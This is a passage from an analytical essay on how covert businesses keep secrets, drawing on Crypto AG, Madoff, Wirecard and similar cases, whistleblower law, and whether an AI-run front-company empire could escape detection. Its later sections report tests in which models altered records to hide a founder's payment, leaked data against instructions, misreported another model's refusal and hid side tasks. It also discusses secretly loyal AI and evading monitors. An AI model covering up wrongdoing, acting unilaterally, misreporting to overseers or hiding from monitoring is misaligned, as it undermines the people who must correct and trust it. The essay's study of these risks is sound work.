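The Prince Group is a Cambodian conglomerate with interests in property, banking and hotels. In October 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged its founder and chairman, Chen Zhi, with fraud and money-laundering conspiracies. They allege that since about 2015 the group also ran compounds where trafficked workers were forced to defraud people online, often by gaining victims' trust over weeks and persuading them to make fake investments. They say the group had dozens of businesses in more than 30 countries. The prosecutors also moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth some $15 billion, in the largest forfeiture claim in the Justice Department's history. The group denied wrongdoing, and no court had tested the allegations when the charges became public.

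The US Treasury sanctioned 146 people and companies it linked to the group, and Britain imposed its own sanctions. Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong seized or froze assets within weeks. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China, and Cambodia's central bank ordered the liquidation of Prince Bank.

Chen was openly the group's chairman, so the secret was what the business did. If the allegations are true, thousands of people knew about the scams, because the workers in the compounds were carrying them out. Many of those workers probably didn't know which company owned the building. The group's hotel and bank staff may have known nothing about the scams.

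People who escaped from Cambodian compounds had been talking to journalists and charities for years. Chinese police reportedly set up a task force to investigate the group in 2020, and Radio Free Asia published a long investigation in 2024. Prosecutors say the group survived this attention by bribing officials and using violence against workers. An AI that hired willing staff for ordinary jobs would have little in common with the compounds, but the group's corporate structure is more relevant. It spread across 30 countries and kept expanding while suspicion grew in several of them. It began to break up when one government published a list linking the companies and other governments acted on it.

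### North Korea's remote IT workers

North Korea sends thousands of computer specialists abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to get remote jobs with foreign companies under false or stolen identities. Most of their pay goes to the government. These workers are hiding from their employers, whereas at Crypto AG the employer was hiding from its staff.

An indictment unsealed in St. Louis in December 2024 alleges that two North Korean-controlled companies, one in China and one in Russia, employed at least 130 IT workers and earned at least $88 million over about six years. All 130 presumably knew they were deceiving their clients. The US Treasury had publicly named and sanctioned both companies in 2018, but the alleged scheme continued until 2023.

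The workers also needed people in the United States. Christina Chapman kept employers' laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers using them appeared to be in the country. In three years she helped them get jobs at 309 American companies, using 68 stolen identities, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. FBI agents searched her house in October 2023 and found more than 90 laptops. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. A month earlier, the Justice Department had announced searches of 29 suspected laptop sites in 16 states.

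A helper like Chapman needs to know that somebody is working under a false name, but not who is ultimately in charge. This makes helpers partial-knowledge insiders. They are also the part of the network that American police can reach, and one search in Arizona exposed placements at hundreds of companies. A nominee director shared by a group of companies creates the same risk, because exposing that one person can expose the whole group.

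Of the six cases, this one is the most relevant to an AI that wants to work or trade under a human identity. It shows that hundreds of employers, some very large, will pay a colleague they have never met in person. The scheme still required a human at a physical address and human workers who could handle a video call. Because the state that controls the workers can punish their families, their silence is poor evidence of how freely hired staff would behave.

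### The cases compared

The estimates of how many people knew are rough, and those for Glomar, Wirecard and the Prince Group are partly guesses. For the Prince Group and the IT workers, I count people as knowing if they knew about the deception they were taking part in, even if they didn't know who controlled it.

| Case | People in the business | How many knew | How long the secret held | First known warning | What ended it |
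|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 180 to over 250 | 2 to 5 inside the company at a time, many more in intelligence services | Almost 50 years | 1977, to Swiss police | Sale in 2018, then leaked official histories in 2020 |
| Glomar Explorer | Probably thousands | Several hundred | 4 years | 1974, after the burglary | Burglary, police gossip and the press |
| Madoff | About 200 | 2 to 15 | At least 16 years | 1992, to the SEC | Money ran out, then a confession |
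| Wirecard | About 5,800 | 4 to 20 | At least 5 years | 2015, in the press | Press reports and audits, then insolvency |
| Prince Group (alleged) | Unknown, at least thousands | Thousands | About 10 years | 2020, Chinese police inquiry | US charges and sanctions |
| Two North Korean IT companies (alleged) | At least 130 | At least 130, plus helpers | About 6 years | 2018, US sanctions | US investigation |

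The share of staff who knew is a bad predictor of how long the secret lasted. Wirecard had the lowest share, well under 1%, and its fraud lasted about a third as long as Madoff's, where the share was between 1% and 7%. The Prince Group allegedly kept going for a decade with thousands of people in on the scams. Dependence on outsiders seems to matter more. Madoff's fraud needed new deposits and Wirecard needed an auditor's signature, and each failed when it couldn't get what it needed. Crypto AG needed neither as long as the CIA was willing to pay its bills.

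Companies that deceived their own staff nevertheless kept the full secret within a small group. At Crypto AG, Madoff's firm and Wirecard, probably no more than 20 people inside the business knew it at any one time, whether the company employed 200 people or 5,800. The Glomar project needed far more insiders because its crew had to handle what the cover story was hiding.

None of the six businesses clearly ended because a willing member of the inner circle turned against it while it could still operate. Madoff and Bellenhaus confessed only after the money was gone. Frutiger and Gill, the insiders who did the most damage, started as unwitting workers and found something wrong, as did the three whistleblowers in Grimes's study. Buehler did almost as much harm to Crypto AG without finding out anything definite. Whoever leaked the CIA's history may be an exception, but by then the company no longer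 existed. According to GPDel, the leaked copy had been in German hands since about 2005, so the source may only have had access to a file.

Warnings came early but achieved little. The time between the first known warning and the end was less than a year for Glomar, about five years for Wirecard, the Prince Group and the North Korean companies, 16 for Madoff and 43 for Crypto AG. Those who received the warnings often had a reason not to pursue them. Swiss intelligence was benefiting from the secret, and the German regulator thought it was protecting a national champion from speculators. The SEC's failure is more discouraging because its staff had no such motive. They had an accurate complaint about Madoff but didn't check whether his trades had taken place. The first warning is also easy to recognise only in hindsight, because agencies receive many similar complaints about honest companies.

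These six cases can't show how often such secrets survive, because all of them came out. States ran or protected three of the businesses, and corrupt officials allegedly protected a fourth, so these four may have lasted longer than unprotected businesses would. Who knew the secret is often still disputed. According to the CIA's history, for instance, Crypto AG's managers told one of its directors, the Swiss politician Georg Stucky, about the owners in 1994, but in 2020 he denied having known.

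Crypto AG itself was almost one of the secrets that nobody can count because they never came out. After the Germans left, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and propped up a third, according to former intelligence officials quoted by the Daily Herald. The leaked histories give no details of either company, so we can't tell how many people worked there or how many of them knew about the CIA's role.

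## Why insiders talk or stay silent

People report wrongdoing less often than they expect to. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange had an experimenter ask 149 students to recommend a disturbing sensory-deprivation study to their friends. Complaint forms for an ethics committee were in the room. 77% of the students wrote the recommendation, 14% refused, and 9% filled in a complaint form. Of 138 other students who were only told about the situation, about 65% predicted that they would have complained.

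### What makes people talk

Insiders are more likely to speak up out of conscience when they can see a victim. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study because doctors were leaving sick men untreated, but an employee who discovers that a profitable battery maker has a secret owner sees nobody suffering. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, found that people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report others, but such people would see little unfairness in a hidden owner.

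A grievance can push an insider who already has moral doubts to talk. Hans Buehler of Crypto AG and Pav Gill of Wirecard both went to journalists after losing their jobs, so the companies may have provoked the leaks they feared.

Money also encourages insiders to talk. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. American health-care companies get much of their income from the government, and a federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. Health care may differ in other ways too, but in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) found that rewards made people more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. It also found that the prospect of public judgment discouraged reporting when the public was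 less aware of the harm, which would make insiders less likely to expose a company whose customers were happy.

Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who helped rich Americans hide money at the Swiss bank UBS, went to the American authorities in 2007 after quarrelling with the bank over his bonus. He also feared prosecution and worried that UBS would leave its bankers to take the blame. He held back information about his biggest client and served about two and a half years in prison. The IRS then paid him a reward of $104 million.

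Some people talk without meaning to expose anything. *The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) found that people had 13 secrets on average and had told someone about all but five of them. Those were personal secrets, and people may be more careful when their income depends on silence. Still, a count of insiders that leaves out spouses and close friends is probably too low.

A potential whistleblower also has to believe that somebody will act. In surveys of US federal employees, a common reason for staying silent has been the expectation that nothing would be done. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a recent example from a letter by 20 Democratic members of Congress. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and were told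 that slowing the tests down would delay the release. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What keeps people quiet

Good pay gives insiders something to lose, especially if it is deferred. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while they were misreporting their finances. Of these companies, those that gave more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. A private front company could offer bonuses instead, but paying a bookkeeper twice the usual salary might make them suspicious.

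Retaliation is common even when the whistleblower is right. Of the employee whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many had to leave their industry or their town. Coworkers who see this happen learn that speaking up is risky.

Complicity can keep someone quiet for years. A nominee director who has signed a false bank form can't report the owner without also admitting to the signature, and each further false form adds to what the director would have to admit. An unwitting worker who has just found something odd has no wrongdoing to admit. This may be one reason why Frutiger and Gill spoke up while the inner circles of their companies didn't.

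But complicity keeps insiders quiet only while they think the secret is safe. Once they expect it to come out, their complicity gives them a reason to confess.

### The race to confess

Suppose a lawyer and a nominee director have both helped a company lie to its bank. If the secret holds, each gains $300,000. If it comes out, each suffers a punishment as bad as losing $1 million, except the first to confess, who neither gains nor loses anything. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each loses $500,000 on average.

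The value of silence depends on how likely the secret is to come out anyway:

| | Director stays silent | Director confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer stays silent** | Each gains $235,000 on average if the risk of exposure is 5%, or loses $350,000 if it is 50% | Lawyer loses $1 million, director breaks even |
| **Lawyer confesses** | Lawyer breaks even, director loses $1 million | Each loses $500,000 on average |

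At a 5% risk of exposure, the lawyer and the director each do better by staying silent, as long as they trust each other. If the lawyer thinks there is more than about a one in three chance that the director will confess, the lawyer does better to confess too. Once the risk passes 23%, confessing is better whatever the other person does. At a 50% risk, for example, both confess and lose $500,000 each on average, although they would have lost only $350,000 each by staying silent.

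Leaks therefore come in clusters. A group might go 15 years without one and then have three in a week because a journalist phoned. A constant leak rate describes the long-run average but not this clustering, and the quiet years are weak evidence of how the group will behave under pressure. Bellenhaus at Wirecard and DiPascali at Madoff's firm both confessed after the collapse, as we would expect from the table.

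Competition authorities deliberately encourage cartel members to race each other to confess. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has guaranteed immunity to the first member that reports a cartel before an investigation begins, as long as it meets certain conditions. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined 20 years of American cases. The number of cartels discovered rose soon after the change and later fell below its old level, as one would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimates that the policy raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%, though both figures depend on his model.

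*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) tested these policies in a laboratory. Leniency deterred people from forming cartels, but the cartels that formed anyway were more stable. When the first to report also got a reward, prices fell to the competitive level. In the example above, any reward over $235,000 would make confessing worthwhile, even if the risk were 5% and the partner were certain to stay silent.

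However, insiders have a reason to race to confess only if they have committed a crime and an authority is willing to forgive it. An insider who has kept a lawful secret about who owns a company gains nothing by confessing first. Leniency would matter much more to the people who signed false declarations than to the designer of the scheme, whom prosecutors would be reluctant to let off.

### Telling each person less

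Compartmentalisation means telling each person only what their job requires. It limits what any one leak can reveal, but it makes the organisation harder to run.

In the classic study, the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) compared three price-fixing conspiracies from the 1950s among American makers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse. Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* reports that these networks didn't follow the same logic of efficiency as legal businesses. Legal businesses tend to decentralise complicated work and use a hierarchy for routine work, whereas the conspirators used a hierarchy for complicated work and decentralised routine work.

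Switchgear and transformers involved regular orders and easy decisions, so those two rings could operate largely without direction from the top, with a buffer between the levels of command. Turbines required harder judgements, so the turbine ring had to centralise its communication, and its top executives lost that buffer.

Being at the centre of a conspiracy raised a person's chance of conviction the most, followed by belonging to one of the decentralised rings. Senior executives were at greater risk in the turbine ring, as were middle managers. So the buffer didn't make a ring safe for its members, and it worked only while there was little to discuss.

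If an AI made all the difficult decisions itself, it might need to tell its managers no more than the transformer ring told its members. But managers also have to handle surprises, and a lender's awkward question or a lawsuit would quickly raise matters that nobody had meant to explain.

Secrecy also weakens trust. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models an organisation whose members can't enforce their agreements in court. If Ann gives Bob incriminating information about herself, he can punish her for letting the group down, which makes her more reliable. But anyone who catches Bob then catches Ann too. If each independently has a one in four chance of being caught, her disclosure raises her own chance from 25% to about 44%. Members who share nothing avoid this added risk, but they can't punish each other for letting the group down.

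The model suggests that investigators can sometimes do better by leaving one member of an organisation entirely alone than by watching everybody equally. When everybody is watched equally, the organisation may settle into isolated pairs, so that each arrest leads to only one other person. If one member is left alone, the others give their information to that member, and the group cooperates less well than it would have in pairs. This depends on the members knowing whom investigators are watching, which is a lot to assume. The model also suggests that investigators have a harder task when a group's daily work is lawful, because they have to choose individuals to watch instead of looking for crimes. They would face this problem with an honest-looking front company.

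Manzi and Calderoni, in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, simulated five years of business for groups modelled on a drug trafficking organisation in Naples. Secretive groups were more likely to survive heavy waves of arrests, but they had given up scale and coordination. The more open groups did better under lighter policing. This trade-off would be particularly awkward for an empire that needs to grow quickly.

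Reorganising under pressure can be dangerous. In *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, Morselli and Petit (2007) followed a network that decentralised while the police were targeting it. They suggest that its flexibility, usually considered a strength, may have contributed to its downfall. Members of the network described by Berlusconi (2021) also chose security over efficiency after police targeted them, but they kept working together after a key player was arrested.

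Companies also find secrets hard to keep because competent employees look beyond their own jobs, as John Hollett did on the Glomar Explorer project and the engineers did at Crypto AG. Employees who don't know there is a secret can't help protect it.

### The law for people inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies are the people most likely to notice an unusually capable model or a large amount of unexplained computing. The law has only recently begun to protect them when they report such things.

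A dispute over exit agreements drew attention to the problem in 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

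In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency, whatever a contract says, but an employee who has signed such an agreement may not know that.

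California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that any employee of these companies can report a breach of the law to the government. Breaches include making a false public statement about catastrophic risks and failing to report a serious incident. The law also protects staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It isn't clear how many employees that includes.

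The danger must be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model evading its developer's control. LawAI points out that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while the law's strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. A whistleblower can also sue for damages, which may worry a company more than the fine.

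Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. All employers covered by the rules must remind staff of their rights in writing every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Contractors get none of these protections, although AI companies often have them test models for dangerous behaviour. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

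In Tegmark's story, a safety engineer elsewhere in the Omegas' company might notice that Prometheus was secretly earning money. SB 53 would clearly protect the engineer as a whistleblower if the company had lied publicly about how it manages catastrophic risks. Otherwise, the engineer would have to explain how the streaming business could cause 50 deaths.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar for protection. It would cover staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors.

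Events at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how much it matters whom an employee talks to. On 1 October the company announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Constantin cites reports that OpenAI had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

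The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would settle the matter.

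Even if the researchers were acting as whistleblowers, the law might not have protected them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who explains that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. Bullock doubts that the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Companies have legitimate secrets, but an employee who distrusts both managers and officials has no one else they can tell with legal protection.

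SB 53 pays no rewards, so an AI-company insider who wants one has to report a violation of some other law. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Its programme covers people who report that a company has misled investors, including investors in private companies. The IRS pays for information about large unpaid tax bills, and the Treasury pays for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations. Anthropic's staff also gained the job protections that federal law provides at listed companies when it went public in November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the listing valued the company at $1.3 trillion.

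### What a front company's employee could report

SB 53 wouldn't normally cover someone who works for a front company, because they aren't employed by an AI developer. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken the law. Whether a front company's employee sees anything they could report under that law depends on their job.

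| Who notices | What they might know | Is there an offence to report? | Who might listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | An AI seems to be giving the orders | Probably not | A journalist |
| Bookkeeper | Money keeps moving between supposedly unrelated companies | Perhaps, if the accounts or tax returns are false | The auditor, the IRS |
| Company lawyer | The bank has a false owner on file | Probably, but confidentiality rules may limit what a lawyer can say | Law enforcement |
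| Nominee director | Someone else controls the company | Only if someone has lied about it | Law enforcement, the bank |

The technician is in the worst position to report a suspicion, because taking orders from an AI is legal, American companies no longer have to report their owners to the Treasury, and no agency is responsible for investigating a boss who may not be human. Andon Labs' café staff could ask the company that had set up the AI. In a covert empire, the technician would naturally start by asking a manager, who might be just as puzzled or might report the question upwards.

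The bookkeeper has better evidence but may not recognise it. Payments between companies have many innocent explanations. To spot a possible lie, the bookkeeper would also need to know what the company told its bank about ownership, and probably can't see that.

Rewards wouldn't do much to encourage insiders to talk either, because the federal programmes pay a share of the money the government collects. If the empire has paid its taxes and cheated no investors, there may be nothing to share. The bookkeeper would risk a job, and perhaps a career, to reveal a false name on a form.

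Journalists may be the most promising audience for a story that is strange but not obviously criminal, as they were for Buehler. They can connect one employee's suspicions with another's, while a tax office looking at a single company may have no reason to. But in California an employee who goes to the press first generally has no whistleblower protection.

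## Whether AI workers keep secrets better than people

Replacing staff with AI would leave fewer people who might bear a grudge or confide in a spouse. But the AI that took over their work would also have the information they had. Models have disclosed confidential information in tests, and they can leave unusually complete records of their work.

### Doing without human cooperation

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about seizing a state rather than running a company. It points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help or warn others. If AI could do all their jobs and obeyed only one person, that check would disappear. In one of the report's examples, a small group develops new weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow".

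In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how officers who had taken power in Ghana eventually handed it back because so many people across society were unhappy with their rule. He suggests that with powerful enough AI, such rulers might be able to replace the people whose help they had lost.

The report also says that a chief executive could tell an AI workforce to make its successors secretly loyal to the executive. Those successors could do the same to theirs, so the secret could pass from one generation of AI to the next without any other human finding out. When a human organisation replaces an insider, another person learns the secret.

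Only part of this applies to business. An AI can replace a company's bookkeeper but not its bank or the tax authority, and a company can't use military force against a bank that refuses to open an account. The report also assumes AI that is better than top human experts at strategy and persuasion, which is far beyond what existed in April 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, but the ones running Andon Labs' shop and café still needed people to step in.

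### Watching the AI and the remaining staff

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether an AI company could hide an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities grow extremely fast. The author thinks AI workers would make hiding it much easier, and asks readers to imagine a human researcher on a secret military project in North Korea. The researcher can't leave for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests and knows the project's leaders monitor every conversation. Such measures are expensive and make people less productive, but they would cost little with software. A model can't leave its workplace, and the company can store everything the model reads and writes and easily erase its memory.

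The company could also use AI to monitor its remaining employees' computers for signs of whistleblowing.

Two of the post's footnotes weaken the case. In the first, "monitored" means that the company can store a model's inputs, internal states and outputs, not that anybody understands them. According to the second, AI workers will do whatever they are told only "insofar as you can check" that they are doing it.

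Monitoring people's computers doesn't stop employees from telling a friend what they remember, and it doesn't cover the lawyers and bankers who work for other firms. If the empire's supposedly unrelated companies shared a monitoring system, the system would itself be evidence of common control. It would also need a rough description of the secret to detect a leak.

The post argues that the public might not believe a whistleblower anyway. People have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they could dismiss "our AI can now design bioweapons" as hype. The author is a little more hopeful that people would believe a claim that an AI had already caused real-world harm. One commenter suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's logs or a large amount of internal correspondence.

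AI agents have broken into real organisations' computers since then, so a story about an AI acting on its own would probably sound less far-fetched today. A technician who said that an AI secretly owned a battery maker would still need documents to support the claim. Overall, the author considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". The obstacles listed in the post include the need to raise money and the difficulty of hiding huge data centres. A covert business empire would have less trouble raising money because it earns its own.

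### Models that report wrongdoing

Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the model acting as an informant. In tests where it saw serious wrongdoing, could operate a computer directly and had instructions to take initiative, it frequently took "very bold action", such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and police, according to the extract in VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior*. The developer Theo Browne then built a test for the same behavior in other models, as Willison reports in *t3dotgg/SnitchBench*.

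By the time of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic was seeing whistleblowing only in tests that placed the model in an organisation deliberately hiding serious harm. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about misconduct inside AI companies, quotes this finding and another, that in a small number of cases the model risked accidentally revealing confidential information, most often by sending data through an outside service to get a task done.

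*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models in simulated office jobs, 20 times each. In one scenario, a model working at an AI company finds an old test result that contradicts a safety claim the company is about to publish, and its managers tell it to drop the matter. The models sent confidential information outside the company in nine of the 260 runs (3.5%), and six of the 13 never did.

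That count leaves out leaks that go through a person. In another run of this scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the company's system blocked the message. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior researcher and helped her word a question for a channel that other companies' researchers could read. She posted it. (Another AI played all the people.)

In a second scenario, a founder who is closing his company has paid himself $35,000 and doesn't want his investors to notice. The models altered records in ways that could hide evidence against him in 119 of 260 runs, or 46%. Some models never did this, and one did it every time. GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the founder's accounts in one run. In another, it told the lawyer handling the closure about the payment, and it later warned the investors while the founder was away, even though he had told it to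 stop.

These models seem much more likely to help with a cover-up than to expose one. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios differ and the researchers were looking for situations where models would misbehave. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. A review of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

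Even a low average rate of disclosure is a problem for someone keeping a secret, because the same model can help in one run and disclose the secret in the next. A lawyer who has kept quiet for five years will probably keep quiet next week, but a model whose memory is repeatedly erased by the owner sees the evidence as if for the first time in every session and has no past complicity to hide. If each such session carried a 3.5% chance of disclosure, the chance of at least one disclosure in 20 sessions would be 51%.

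But ordinary work at an honest company would rarely look like these scenarios. A model that schedules deliveries for a battery maker would have no evidence that anyone is being harmed, and a hidden owner alone may not look like serious wrongdoing.

Developers don't want their models to inform on users without permission. Lynch and colleagues note that OpenAI's rules forbid a model to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", while Anthropic instructs Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue. A refusal reveals nothing to outsiders, but the owner then needs a person to do the job, and that person may become another insider.

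*AIs as Whistleblowers*, by contrast, proposes official channels for AI companies' own systems to report misconduct. The essay argues that as AI does more of the research, employees may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot misconduct, while AI agents will be reading the files and messages that contain the evidence. It accepts that AI informants could produce huge numbers of false alarms and make staff feel watched, and that a company could quietly sabotage the channels.

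Somebody would still have to take an AI's reports seriously. In one of the 2025 tests, Claude wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration about a fictional drug company. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* asked what a compliance officer would do with a report from an AI agent. An AI can attach the relevant files, which would help, but models also invent things, so an investigator would have to check everything.

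A further problem is that an AI assigned to watch another may misreport the other's behavior. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had in fact refused on ethical grounds. When they told Claude Mythos Preview that an honest answer would help train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. When they told it that an honest answer would protect the refusals, the figure fell to 16.7%.

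GPT-5.5 and models from three other companies gave wrong answers at most 14.4% of the time under the first condition, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about. An owner who relied on AI supervisors couldn't be sure they would report a disobedient AI worker, and a model provider that uses AI to look for misuse has the same problem.

### Records and conspicuous mistakes

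Investigators can examine AI agents' reasoning more directly than they can human conspirators'. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by August the evaluation group METR had published an investigation of their behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites that investigation. In Madoff's case, the courts never settled whether everyone close to the fraud knew what it was.

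Old records can also expose conduct that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that an outside tester found the model had read files beyond its test environment in one of thousands of trials. The tester then searched earlier results and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same on that test.

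Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models. The new model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and behaved erratically in fewer than 0.001%. In one erratic case, the model was counting alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count. At these rates, a business whose AI produced a million outputs a year would have fewer than 100 cases of working around restrictions and fewer than ten of erratic behavior.

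Some mistakes by AI workers are easy for outsiders to notice. Lynch and colleagues recount how an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a free software project. When a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. If a front company's AI did this, journalists would soon ask who was in charge.

Somebody discovered all of these incidents, so they have the same selection bias as Grimes's three scandals. Records may also become less revealing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but that is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected such deception.

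The records are useful only to people who can see them, and a covert empire wouldn't invite investigators in.

### Who outside could see what

What outsiders can see depends on whether there are people behind the empire and, if so, whether they own the model or rent it.

| Who is behind the empire | Who certainly knows that an AI runs it | What a model provider could see | Who else might notice |
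|---|---|---|---|
| A group that owns its model | The group | Nothing, if the model runs on the group's own computers | Suppliers of chips and electricity |
| A group that rents a model | The group | The account, the payments, the amount of use and any conversations it checks or keeps | Whoever handles the payments |
| An AI acting for itself | Possibly nobody | The same as for a group, depending on whether the AI rents | The developer whose model it is |

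**A group that owns its model** controls the logs and can decide how long to keep them. If it rents servers to run the model, the hosting company can at least see how much computing it uses. If the group works inside an AI company, as Tegmark's Omegas do, colleagues might also notice its activity, and the company's monitoring systems might record it.

Owning an AI model doesn't guarantee that it will keep secrets. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* tested open-source models, which anyone can download and run, in 128 scenarios involving confidential documents. The models overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time. Their actions included whistleblowing and sending data out, but also tampering with evidence, so not every override would have exposed a secret. An owner could train the model to be more obedient, but the retrained model would itself be evidence.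 Forethought recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code that trained it.

A group that rents a model lets its provider see the whole business, which no bookkeeper or banker can. If 100 of the group's companies use the same provider, its records might show that they receive the same instructions or pay from related accounts. If the provider kept those records, it could also search them years later, after a journalist or the police named one of the companies.

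But a provider probably wouldn't notice such an empire unprompted. Anthropic's strictest safeguards look for dangerous work in fields such as biology and hacking, and orders for battery parts wouldn't trigger them. Anthropic monitors its own staff closely, but that doesn't show how closely it watches customers. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while organisations that want the less restricted Mythos 5.2 must apply through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An empire that needed only ordinary business help would have no reason to apply, so the provider would learn less about it.

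**An AI acting for itself** might have no insider who knew the whole scheme, so nobody could confess to all of it. The developer's monitoring could still catch the AI if it used the developer's computers without permission, and if it rented computers elsewhere, it would need an account and a way to pay. The people it hired could also work out that the board was simulated, like the spokespeople in Tegmark's second story.

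An AI would also find it harder to recover from a partial leak. If a reporter discovers that 20 companies share a hidden owner, and the owner is a billionaire who wanted privacy, he can come forward and many people will lose interest. An AI would have to find someone to pose as the owner, and that person would have to answer questions from banks and tax authorities for years.

### How the risk of a leak changes

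AI would most reduce leaks by employees who don't know the secret at first but then notice something, as Frutiger and Gill did, because AI can increasingly do the kind of work that led them to the truth. The number of former employees who know something would also stop growing.

Nominee directors and the control person named to the bank would remain, because the law requires a human in those positions. Outside lawyers and bankers would remain too. Each of these people would be as likely to reveal the secret as before, and would make up a larger share of the people who could reveal it.

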